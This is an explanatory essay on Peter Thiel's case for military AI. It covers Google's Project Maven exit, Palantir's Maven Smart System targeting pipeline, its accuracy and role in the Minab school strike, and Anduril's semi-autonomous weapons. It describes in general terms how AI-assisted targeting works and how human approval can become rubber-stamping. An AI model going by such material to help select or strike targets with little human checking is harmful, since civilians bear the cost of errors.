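# Peter Thiel, Palantir and the case for military and government AI

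## Why does Thiel call AI a military technology?

Peter Thiel argues that artificial intelligence is a military technology and that American companies should build it for their own government. He is an American investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal, the software company Palantir and the venture capital firm Founders Fund, and invested early in Facebook and OpenAI, according to The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel*. He was born in Frankfurt in 1967, left Germany with his parents at age one and later founded a conservative student paper at Stanford, as Grimberg recounts in *Deutschland, ein Springer-Märchen* (2026).

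Thiel, Alex Karp and several other entrepreneurs started Palantir in 2003. According to Newswav's *Surveillance tech giant Palantir posts manifesto on X*, its best-known customers are the US Army, the New York Police Department and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. Palantir's software combines data that an organisation holds in separate places so that analysts can search it together. Thiel chairs the company and Karp runs it. Karp and Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer, do most of the public speaking about Palantir's work for governments, but their views are not necessarily Thiel's. Founders Fund invests in young companies, including the weapons maker Anduril. Thiel was also an early investor in DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, and his best-known statement on AI and war is an attack on Google.

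### Google leaves Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, a programme to bring AI into military intelligence, at first by detecting objects in drone video. The Defense Department wanted to turn its mass of data into "actionable intelligence and insights" (quoted in Global News). Google supplied some of the AI.

In spring 2018, Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, in a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai. The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when The New York Times reported on it in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. The signers believed that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked it to leave the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They warned that taking part would damage Google's brand beyond repair at a time when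 the public already feared weaponised AI, as CBS News quoted in *Google Employees Demand Company Stop Work On U.S. Military Project*. They also worried that the military would use the technology to refine drone strikes, which Diane Greene, a Google director, insisted would not happen. Nearly 4,000 employees later signed, and about a dozen resigned in May, according to the Software Ethics Casebook.

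In June, Google decided to let the contract lapse and published a set of AI principles. The staff got less than they had asked for. Casilli noted in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (2018) that the company pledged not to develop AI weapons but said it would still work with the military. Palantir later took a central part in Maven.

### The speech and the essay

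Thiel took the matter up a year later, in July 2019, in his opening speech at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. He described the kind of AI that DeepMind developed as a potential "military weapon" and accused Silicon Valley of being far less honest about this than the nuclear physicists of the 1940s, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Peter Thiel urges US probe of Google's 'seemingly treasonous' acts* (2019). He then asked Google three questions, which the technology blogger John Gruber (2019) quoted in full. He asked how many foreign intelligence agencies had infiltrated its "Manhattan Project for AI" and whether its senior managers believed that Chinese intelligence had thoroughly infiltrated them. He also asked whether that was why they had made the "seemingly treasonous" decision to work with the Chinese military and not with the American one, because they reasoned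 that anything they withheld would be stolen anyway.

Thiel gave no evidence of any infiltration. President Donald Trump, whom Thiel had supported, still told reporters that his agencies would see "if there's any truth to it", Fox Business reported in *Peter Thiel*.

Thiel's essay "Good for Google, Bad for America", published in The New York Times that August, makes an argument that does not depend on claims about spies. In a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Peter Thiel blames Silicon Valley elitism for Google's AI work with China*, he told readers to "forget the sci-fi fantasy" and wrote that the power of existing AI lay in "relatively mundane tasks like computer vision and data analysis". He argued that any army would want those tools, whether to gain an advantage in intelligence or to get through an enemy's defences in cyberwarfare. He concluded that "A.I. is a military technology"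 and added that generals would be the first to use the tools then in development.

Thiel then pointed to China's policy of linking civilian research and industry with the armed forces, which he called "civil-military fusion" (the usual English term is military-civil fusion). He claimed that China's constitution now required researchers to share all work done in the country with the People's Liberation Army (PLA). He also cited Ash Carter, a defence secretary under President Obama, who had said that people working in China cannot know whether their project is for the military.

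Google opened an AI lab in Beijing in 2017 and abandoned Maven in 2018. Thiel called the two decisions "shocking" and thought "naïve" was the most charitable word for them. He blamed parochialism. He wrote that people on a comfortable Californian campus could talk of "borderless" benefits while dealing with a state that had put a border around the internet.

### Testing the premises

The first premise described military AI fairly in 2019, since Maven applied computer vision to drone footage. But software that finds a truck in a video can also find a tumour in a scan, so it is a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military uses. Its value to an army does not make the military use the main one. The forecast about generals has been less accurate. Chatbots such as Google's Gemini went to the public first, and in April 2026 Google was still only close to a deal for classified military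 use of Gemini, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*.

Thiel's claim about Chinese law is wrong. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, discusses his sentence and names him. He seems to have had in mind an October 2017 amendment to the constitution of the Chinese Communist Party, which binds only party members. The state's constitution contains no such rule. The party's constitution lists military-civil fusion as only one of seven strategies for officials to carry out, alongside others such as rural revitalisation and sustainable development. CNAS found no statute that makes participation compulsory, and a draft law on fusion had made little progress since 2018. Vice President Mike Pence and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo made much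 the same claim as Thiel.

One could argue in Thiel's defence that written law matters little in a one-party state. CNAS concedes much of this. If the Chinese government badly wants a company's technology, it can get it through pressure outside the law, and the National Security Law of 2015 gives every citizen and enterprise a vague duty to safeguard security. But CNAS disputes that forced transfers are routine. Companies stall, as the ride-hailing firm Didi did when it answered a regulator's demand for user data with paper printouts. In 2019 Chinese experts estimated that only 2 percent of the country's private high-tech firms did defence work, mostly in auxiliary roles, up from less than 1 percent in 2010. Firms with foreign investors could not obtain the licences needed to participate fully in military-civil fusion, a restriction directly relevant to a lab owned by Google.

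More recent evidence gives Thiel more support. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned firms and research institutes with long-standing defence ties still led, making up eleven of the top fifteen suppliers. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, close to three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and these won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Some civilian universities with no well-documented defence links also won contracts. The dataset excludes classified contracts, so the PLA's actual AI procurement is certainly larger.

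Civilian AI does reach the Chinese army in quantity, much of it because firms bid for the business. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion policy is the cause. None of this evidence tracks the output of a foreign-owned lab. More simply, military users can draw on openly shared AI tools, and CNAS points out that this holds for American tools as well as Chinese ones. A PLA institute can read a paper Google publishes from California as easily as one from Google's Beijing office.

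Neither Google nor DeepMind was immediately available when Business Insider asked about the essay. Google's standing position was that it did not work with the Chinese military and had a number of projects under way with the US Defense Department. Those projects weaken Thiel's contrast, because Google had left one Pentagon programme but stayed in others. Google's denial that it worked with the Chinese military does not address his claim that the military could take the lab's results with or without Google's cooperation, though Thiel offered no specific evidence that it had done so.

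### From dual use to duty

Even if Thiel had been right about China in every detail, that alone would not have given Google a reason to renew the Maven contract. It would have been a good reason to close the company's Beijing lab, but a company can decline to help either army. In 2018 Peter Asaro, who writes on the ethics of military robots, asked whether a global company with intimate access to the lives of billions should bolster one country's military dominance at all. Google staff made a related argument in their letter, that the company could not hand moral responsibility for its technology to third parties.

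Thiel needs a further premise to establish a duty. He might hold that American companies owe their government help with defence, or that refusing such help while a rival arms itself amounts to taking the rival's side. The word "treasonous" suggests the second. Stratfor's *Google's AI Work in China Stirs Questions of Allegiance and National Security* (2019) treated allegiance as the real subject of the dispute. The strength of the second argument depends on how much the Pentagon loses when one supplier withdraws. It lost little in the case of Maven, because other contractors continued the work. Thiel's argument would have been strongest if every capable company had refused, because the loss would then have been serious.

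The comparison with China is also awkward because Chinese scholars use the term "military-civil fusion" for the American system too, CNAS reports, and Chinese experts regard the United States as the most "fused" country of all. CNAS partly credits the rule of law, which lets companies work with the government without fear that it will intrude on them or take their technology. Companies would keep that protection under a moral duty to work with the government, which they could reject, but a legal duty would make the American system more like the Chinese one that Thiel described.

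Some of the criticism was about Thiel himself. Gizmodo's *New York Times Publishes Anti-Google Rant* criticized the newspaper for not telling readers that he sat on the board of Facebook, which competed with Google for advertising. Thiel also never mentions Palantir in the essay, although it already worked with the US military and stood to gain if software companies came to see such work as respectable. These interests are a reason to want evidence for the claims he asked readers to take on trust, though they don't refute them. One of those claims, about the Chinese constitution, failed when CNAS checked it.

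### Google's return and the pace of AI

Google has since moved most of the way to the position Thiel wanted it to take. In 2025 it dropped its pledge not to develop AI weapons. In April 2026 about 600 employees, including staff from DeepMind and the cloud division, urged Pichai to refuse classified Pentagon work, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon AI deals* (2026). They feared that the military could use Google's models for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance without the staff finding out. Google still agreed that year to supply classified networks. The 2018 protest, which succeeded, had drawn at least five times as many signatures.

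Thiel's picture of AI is out of date. In 2019 he told readers to forget science fiction, and he thought it was unclear whether DeepMind had moved any closer to general AI, a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. By late 2026 a single general-purpose model can write software, do research mathematics and carry out long tasks as an agent. Computer vision and data analysis are a small part of what an army might want from such a model.

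Thiel had argued since 2011 that technological progress outside computing stalled around 1970. In September 2026 he told Mathias Döpfner, head of the German publisher Axel Springer, that he had revised this view "to some extent" and that people now debated whether AI was advancing too quickly. This account comes from *Peter Thiel*, an AI-assisted summary in an archive of executives' interviews. In October, Seyfferth (2026) reported in *Peter Thiel lehnt jede KI-Pause ab* that Thiel rejects any pause, wants AI to advance as fast as possible, and regards the movement behind the AI company Anthropic as cult-like.

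This is in tension with what he told the podcaster Joe Rogan in August 2024. Rogan was imagining machines that improve themselves without end. Thiel replied that AI would turn out "even more dangerous" to the extent that the military and competition with China drove the work, according to the transcript in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*. In 2019 he had treated the military value of AI simply as a reason for American firms to help. He could perhaps leave out the risks when AI meant sorting drone footage, but that is much harder to do with systems that act on their own.

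### Karp's argument from debt

Thiel's essay needed a reason for companies to owe their government something, and Karp has supplied one. In 2025 he and Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs, published *The Technological Republic*, which opens by warning that Silicon Valley has lost its sense of direction. In April 2026 Palantir condensed the book into 22 points and posted them on X, where they had 32 million views within days (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The first point, quoted in Gülen's *Palantir faces criticism after publishing ideological manifesto* (2026), is that Silicon Valley owes "a moral debt to the country that made its rise possible" and that its engineers have an "affirmative obligation" to take part in national defence. Other points, which appear in torre.news' *What's in Palantir's 'Technofascist' manifesto?*, are that free societies need hard power, that software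 will be its basis in this century, and that someone will build AI weapons in any case, so the only question is who.

Thiel based his 2019 case on China and on what AI could do. The book and the post, neither of which he wrote, argue from gratitude and inevitability instead.

The debt is real enough, since government money and private industry together produced the integrated circuit, GPS and the internet. But an engineer might meet it through taxes or civilian research, or by refusing to build a weapon that he or she believes will harm the country, as the Google employees who signed the 2018 letter could say they did. And even if AI weapons are inevitable, a company has reason to build them only if its involvement changes who gets them first or how they behave.

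Reviewers of the manifesto were mostly scathing. Critics quoted in DW's *Palantir* (2026) called it evidence of "techno-fascism". Karpf (2026), in *Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat*, recalled thinking a year earlier that the book should have been a tweet. The torre.news article makes a more useful objection, that the 22 points continue a sales pitch, because governments in the world they describe would need much more of what Palantir sells. Palantir published the post from its own account, so its commercial interest was clear.

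## What did Palantir build for Project Maven after Google left, and how well does it work?

Palantir built the Maven Smart System, software that combines sensor data and AI detections in one interface, where US commanders now find targets and plan strikes. Thiel wrote in 2019 that computer vision and data analysis would be valuable to any army, and the system gives some evidence on whether he was right. There is good evidence that it makes targeting faster. The evidence on its accuracy is more limited and less favorable, and no public data show that it has reduced civilian deaths.

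### How Palantir got the work

The move from Google to Palantir was less direct than the common account, in which Palantir took over Google's contract after the 2018 protest. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, retells the history from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, for which Manson conducted hundreds of interviews. Google's algorithms continued to support Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The Maven team then kept using them while another company maintained the code. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work, which cut the Pentagon off from the algorithms.

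Early users saw Maven's detections in whatever program they already had for watching drone footage. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven until late 2021, wanted a single platform for video, data and detections. In 2018 he began working on one with several organisations, including Palantir and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, and Palantir's prototype largely won. Cukor already knew the company's products, having helped bring its data software to Afghanistan in 2011. There, it once showed that US forces had raided the same location at least 20 times. The Maven work came when Palantir's Pentagon business seemed to be winding down, and one member of the team told Manson that it "brought Palantir back to life".

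Palantir was never Maven's only supplier. In *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, Poulson (2023) used public records to show that Amazon and Microsoft had received at least $50 million for work on Maven, and called the story that Palantir took over from Google "questionable".

Poulson also traced Palantir's early contracts. One worth $91.2 million ran from September 2020 to November 2022, and a related AI contract had paid out $56.1 million by May 2023. That month the Pentagon published its reasons for buying another $13 million of the software without competition, arguing that rival systems would need dozens or even hundreds of additional data connections.

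In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract worth $480 million. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that it would extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or field. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract ceiling by $795 million, to about $1.3 billion. NATO bought its own version that spring.

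On March 9, 2026, in the second week of the Iran war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a "program of record", a formally approved programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for the system and a companion platform for managing battles. These details come from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS estimates that the system has roughly 80,000 users, based on a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

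### One target, from sensor to strike

CSIS pieced together how the system works from Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and Manson's reporting. The system first collects data, which can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents, and places it on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Analysts used to consult several disconnected terminals and sometimes carried printouts between them. Cukor estimated that they spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

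Suppose a drone films a truck that may be carrying a missile launcher. A computer-vision model finds and labels the truck, and a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. These models come mainly from organisations other than Palantir. Several defence contractors helped to train them, and from 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the military, managed their production. Palantir's main contribution is the platform that combines the models' detections with other information.

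A person then confirms or rejects the label. If the truck becomes a target, the system lists the aircraft and other weapons within reach and ranks them by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user chooses one and orders the strike, then checks the damage through the same sensor feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work previously required "about eight or nine systems".

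The military calls this arrangement "a human in the loop," meaning that a person must approve a strike before the system carries it out. The moderator of a Council on Foreign Relations panel on the Iran war noted that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, has said that humans make the final decisions on strikes.

Palantir later connected large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to Maven through a product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Analysts can ask about the battlefield in ordinary language and get possible courses of action in reply. The models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections, summarise documents and help staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies. These features have run on Anthropic's Claude, whose future in the system is uncertain because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

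An unnamed official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats both numbers but cites no test that supports them.

### Evidence of speed

The best-known productivity figure comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that, with the Maven Smart System, roughly 20 people in the corps could match the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many regarded that cell as the most efficient in US military history.

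That is a striking saving in labour, even if the software accounts for only part of it. Communications and sensors improved a great deal between 2003 and 2023, and an exercise lacks much of the confusion of a war. The comparison also measures only how much work the cell got through, not how many of the targets were the right ones.

Maven was tested in a real war in Ukraine. From spring 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps used it to find Russian targets and passed them to Ukrainian forces as "points of interest", a phrase chosen so that the United States would not appear to be fighting Russia directly. These often included a time, an elevation and a slightly imprecise location. According to Kraus, the corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest. These figures count leads sent to the Ukrainians and do not show how many targets they attacked or hit.

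The Maven Smart System helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. CSIS says this is ten times what was possible before the system, but does not explain the baseline. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 after one month. Software was only one reason for the pace, which also depended on how many missiles and aircraft were ready and on a list of targets in the region that Centcom had spent decades compiling.

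The pace of the strikes did not win the war. Nearly nine months later, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Thiel claimed in 2019 that such tools would give an army an advantage, and they did help US forces strike faster, but a targeting system cannot determine whether faster strikes serve the aims of a war.

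### Evidence of accuracy

When the Maven team sent its first algorithms to Somalia in late 2017, special operations troops found them useless and disconnected them. The software improved, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human observers had missed. Kraus reports that even then, more than half of its detections were wrong.

Later figures were better, but Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts. Its rate fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, took these numbers from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. The data is old by AI standards, and today's models are probably much better. CSIS says performance has improved dramatically "by all accounts" but gives no new accuracy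 rate. It also says the system can speed up decisions without losing rigour. That conclusion depends on people checking the labels properly, which becomes harder as the number of labels grows.

A correct detection by Maven can still lead to a strike on civilians. In October 2019 US special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that the vehicle carried three farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed two of them, and the third, a father of five named Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

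The algorithm correctly detected a vehicle, but its output could not show the commander who was inside or why they were there, and the legality of the strike depended on those facts. An accuracy rate for detecting objects is therefore a poor measure of how often a military attacks the right people.

### Does better AI spare civilians?

Karp argues that Maven lets the United States "target more precisely, more accurately, more quickly", in remarks quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO* (2026). In 2021, a US drone strike in which Maven played no part killed ten civilians in Kabul. A member of the Maven team afterwards wrote that the ten would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone cameras.

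The idea is sensible, since software does not tire of watching video and may spot a child near a building when an analyst has looked away. It could also shorten the checks that protect civilians without weakening them. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that in 2015 approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, because some rules required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. But a Google engineer who had opposed the Maven contract told Manson that people always say AI will save lives and "don't really specify how". The claim about Kabul is a guess about what an algorithm would have detected and whether the crew would have believed it.

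One objection is that a human in the loop adds little protection if they approve the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession, as one officer described doing to Manson: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Foreign Policy In Focus makes the same point about Iran, arguing that someone who sees only a final recommendation and has seconds to decide is not exercising independent judgment. General Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps when it supported Ukraine, expects that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

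The other main objection is that AI could increase the number of strikes. Suppose AI halves the number of civilians who die in an average strike, but also lets a commander carry out ten times as many strikes. Civilian deaths would then rise fivefold. But if the military would have attacked all the same targets without AI, only more slowly, civilian deaths would halve. Much of the argument about civilian harm therefore depends on whether commanders use the time they save to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets.

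The available data don't show whether Maven protects civilians. Shabibi, working with Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, examined Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (2026), the version of the investigation on Airwars' site, reports that civilian harm increased and finds no evidence that the AI reduced it. The number of US strikes that Maven assisted remains classified, so the rise may have had other causes. The finding still counts against the claim that the technology has already been shown to protect civilians.

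In February 2024 a Centcom official publicly linked Maven to particular strikes for the first time, saying it had helped to identify targets for a set of attacks in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted that those attacks had caused one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. For the Iran war, Vision of Humanity cites the Human Rights Activists News Agency's count of more than 1,700 civilian deaths. That total covers the whole war and does not show whether more or fewer civilians would have died without Maven.

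### The school in Minab

The deadliest incident came on the first day of the Iran war, when two Tomahawk missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children (Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*). Other counts are as high as 175.

Early reports mostly did not blame AI for the school strike. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was "unlikely" to be the cause and that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied the outdated label, according to Gizmodo. Former officers gave a similar account to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. They believed that planners had chosen the compound as a target well in advance and that analysts had missed a new wall and a separate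 entrance in satellite images. Albergotti argued that AI would probably have caught the mistake.

The records support the explanation of human error. Builders had apparently finished separating the school from the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a note about them. The note was in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the people who planned the strike never saw it. Palantir's software is meant to combine scattered information like this, but it can only use sources that the military connects to it.

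In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon publish the findings of its inquiry into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not done so by late September, but officials involved in the inquiry had described it to Bloomberg, whose account Torpey summarises. They said that some Centcom staff relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System. The staff had entered the Minab site into the system along with other candidates, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected the software to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why.

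On this account, Maven played a part in the strike but did not create the false record. It passed the error along quickly, and some users wrongly believed it was checking for such errors. This also fits most of the reporting from March, which dealt mainly with where the bad information came from. The account rests on anonymous descriptions of an unpublished inquiry, so it could change if the Pentagon releases the full report.

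The officials also described other failures. The demand for an overwhelming first day left less time to confirm each target. The Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent over several years, and Centcom's had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch. Lawfare argued that the real fault was the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, whether or not it used AI. The staff cuts support that view, but a tool that reduces hours of work on a target list to minutes also makes it easier to run a war with too few people checking the targets.

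A United Nations fact-finding mission went further, finding "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack in the strike. The mission concluded that the missiles had hit the building they were aimed at, which rules out a stray shot at the base next door, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission's report is not legally binding. The White House and the State Department rejected it, and the Trump administration has not accepted responsibility for the strike.

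### Palantir's response

Torpey reports that a Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg the company was not responsible for data quality or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Two people who know the contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. Palantir may well be right about how responsibility was divided.

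It is a less convincing reason to think the software could not have helped. After the strike on the school, Palantir added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies people may have missed. These have reportedly caught some anomalies, so the company could evidently build something close to what users at Centcom had expected.

Palantir has since emphasized civilian protection more in public. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (November 2026) described this focus and linked it to the challenge the company faces in a divided Washington. The company's Collateral Concern Check Framework requires operators to search for schools, hospitals and housing near a proposed target before they go ahead, using data sources that users choose and maintain. The school in Minab had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, so a check that included either could have found it,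 while one limited to the military's own databases would have returned a Revolutionary Guard facility.

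## Why did Founders Fund back Anduril, and who should set limits on AI weapons?

Palantir's software helps people choose targets, while Anduril builds machines that can do part of the fighting themselves. Founders Fund has backed Anduril since 2017. The company's founders say that cheap autonomous weapons will deter China, which is plausible but unproven. Thiel has deferred to Israel's army on how it uses AI, and the Pentagon wants American suppliers to defer to it similarly. There are good reasons to let governments run wars, but a supplier is still responsible for what it chooses to sell.

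### A company that Founders Fund helped to start

Palmer Luckey, who designed the Oculus virtual-reality headset, met Founders Fund partner Trae Stephens at the firm's retreat on a Canadian island in 2014. Luckey had just sold Oculus to Facebook for at least $2 billion. Built In's *Anduril's AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever* reports that Facebook fired him in 2017 after he donated to a pro-Trump group, though the company has said that politics was not the reason. Months later, Luckey and Stephens founded Anduril with Brian Schimpf, Matt Grimm and Joseph Chen. Contrary Research lists Schimpf as chief executive and Stephens as executive chairman. Stephens, Schimpf and Grimm had all worked at Palantir.

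Founders Fund backed Anduril's first funding round in August 2017, which raised about $17.5 million (Komo, *How much has Anduril Industries raised?*). Two years later, Anduril was worth more than $1 billion (Marinova, 2019, *Secretive Defense Tech Startup Anduril Reaches Unicorn Status*). Founders Fund and Sands Capital led a round in 2024 that raised the valuation to $14 billion. In June 2025, Founders Fund invested $1 billion, its largest investment to date, as part of a $2.5 billion round at a valuation of $30.5 billion (Fortune, 2025). Other firms led the next round, in May 2026, which raised $5 billion at a valuation of $61 billion.

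In October 2026 Anduril let employees sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $90 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*). That is about 41 times its 2025 revenue of $2.2 billion, so investors are paying mostly for weapons that Anduril has yet to sell.

Anduril's largest agreement is with the US Army. In March 2026 the Army combined roughly 120 to 130 existing orders into one contract worth up to $20 billion over five to ten years. *A turning point at the Pentagon* (Mathews, 2026) reports that the Army does not have to spend that much and that the first new order was for $87 million. In October Anduril also announced a Navy shipyard contract worth up to $2.9 billion.

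### What the machines do without a person

Anduril's control software, Lattice, uses data from cameras, radars and other sensors to identify objects such as drones and track them on one map. It also sends instructions to machines, so one operator can direct several at once. The US military uses Lattice for drone defense, where it can detect, classify and follow an incoming drone without human help. Whether a person must approve the shot depends on the weapon and the customer's rules.

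Anduril's Fury is a jet-powered drone meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. In April 2024 the Air Force kept Anduril and General Atomics in its programme for such aircraft and dropped Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The Fury first flew in October 2025, "semi-autonomously from the start with no operator on a stick" (DroneXL, 2026). It followed a mission plan and adjusted its own controls and throttle while people on the ground supervised.

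The Fury flies itself, but that does not make it an autonomous weapon, meaning one that can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The Air Force says that people will decide when it fires. That limit comes from policy more than from engineering, because the Fury would need only target-recognition software and different rules to attack by itself. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban such weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

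### The case for cheap weapons

Thiel has said little in public about why his firm backed Anduril. His 2019 argument that AI is a military technology would explain the investment, but the detailed case comes from Luckey and Stephens.

On many large weapons programmes, the Pentagon pays a contractor's costs and adds a fee, so the contractor loses little when the work runs late. Luckey wants Anduril instead to develop products with its own money and sell them once they work. He links this approach to deterring China. In a 2025 TED talk, he imagined a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which American forces ran out of munitions within days. He argued that autonomous weapons, built cheaply and in large numbers, would make up the shortage and persuade China not to attack.

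Stephens also makes a moral case. According to Fortune (2026), he casually brings up Augustine's doctrine of just war, a Christian tradition about when a war is permissible and how soldiers may fight it. The tradition requires soldiers to spare civilians, which could favour weapons that hit only their intended targets. But precision doesn't protect civilians when the target is a mistake, as it was at the school in Minab.

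### Doubts about cost, performance and deterrence

The Army contract will test Luckey's claim about risk. Every order under it has a fixed price, so Anduril must pay for any overrun. Matthew Steckman, the company's president, told Mathews that the goal was to move risk from government to industry. Boeing accepted a similar arrangement for a tanker aircraft and lost more than $7 billion on it. A loss that size would be over three times Anduril's yearly revenue, and it would also hurt Army units that depended on the company's products.

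Critics also say the technology is unreliable. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Anduril's drone boats had failed during a Navy exercise and that Ukrainian forces had stopped using its Altius attack drones after crashes and missed targets. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of testing. That is a fair defence of a prototype, but it is weaker for the Altius, which soldiers were using in a war. Schimpf told Semafor that established contractors were trying to "knock us down a peg" and would "fight dirty". Those contractors do have a motive to spread such stories, but the stories could still be true.

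Deterrence is the hardest part of the case to check. If China does not invade Taiwan, Anduril's weapons may have been the reason, or China may never have intended to invade. China can also respond by building more drones, and its factories already make most of the world's small civilian ones. Weapons that put no pilot at risk could make leaders on both sides more willing to start a fight. Thiel's own warning to Rogan about competition with China supports this concern. He could still argue that falling behind would be worse, but Anduril's backers would then have to show that its weapons reduce the danger more than the arms race increases it.

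### Germany asks about Thiel

Thiel also holds a stake in Stark, a German company that makes attack drones. In February 2026, members of the German parliament questioned whether the army should buy weapons from a company partly owned by an American billionaire with his political views. The government answered that he had only a small minority stake and no control over the business. The parliament's budget committee approved the first order later that month.

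The German politicians were asking much the same question about Thiel that he had asked about Google in 2019, which was whose side a supplier of military technology is on. They also had an easier way to protect themselves than the one Thiel offered in his speech, because a buyer can check who owns a company and put conditions in the contract.

### Thiel's answer on Lavender

Thiel's most direct comments on who should control military AI came in May 2024 at the Cambridge Union, a student debating society. He was answering a question about Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli army used to list suspected militants in Gaza.

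+972 Magazine had described Lavender a month earlier, citing Israeli intelligence officers. According to Responsible Statecraft's summary of its findings, the system scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and the resulting list had more than 37,000 people on it in the first months of the war. Officers used the system's identifications with little human checking, though they knew about 10 percent were wrong. Another program alerted them when a listed man was at home, where the army often attacked with unguided bombs.

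If the error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. The Israeli army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of deaths, and it excludes relatives and neighbours killed in strikes on homes. The army disputed the report. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts examined each target themselves.

Thiel answered that he was not "on top of all the details" and that his "bias is to defer to Israel". He believed that the Israeli army "gets to decide what it wants to do" and was "broadly in the right". He said that arguing over every detail would mean conceding that the Middle East "should be micromanaged from Cambridge", an idea he called absurd.

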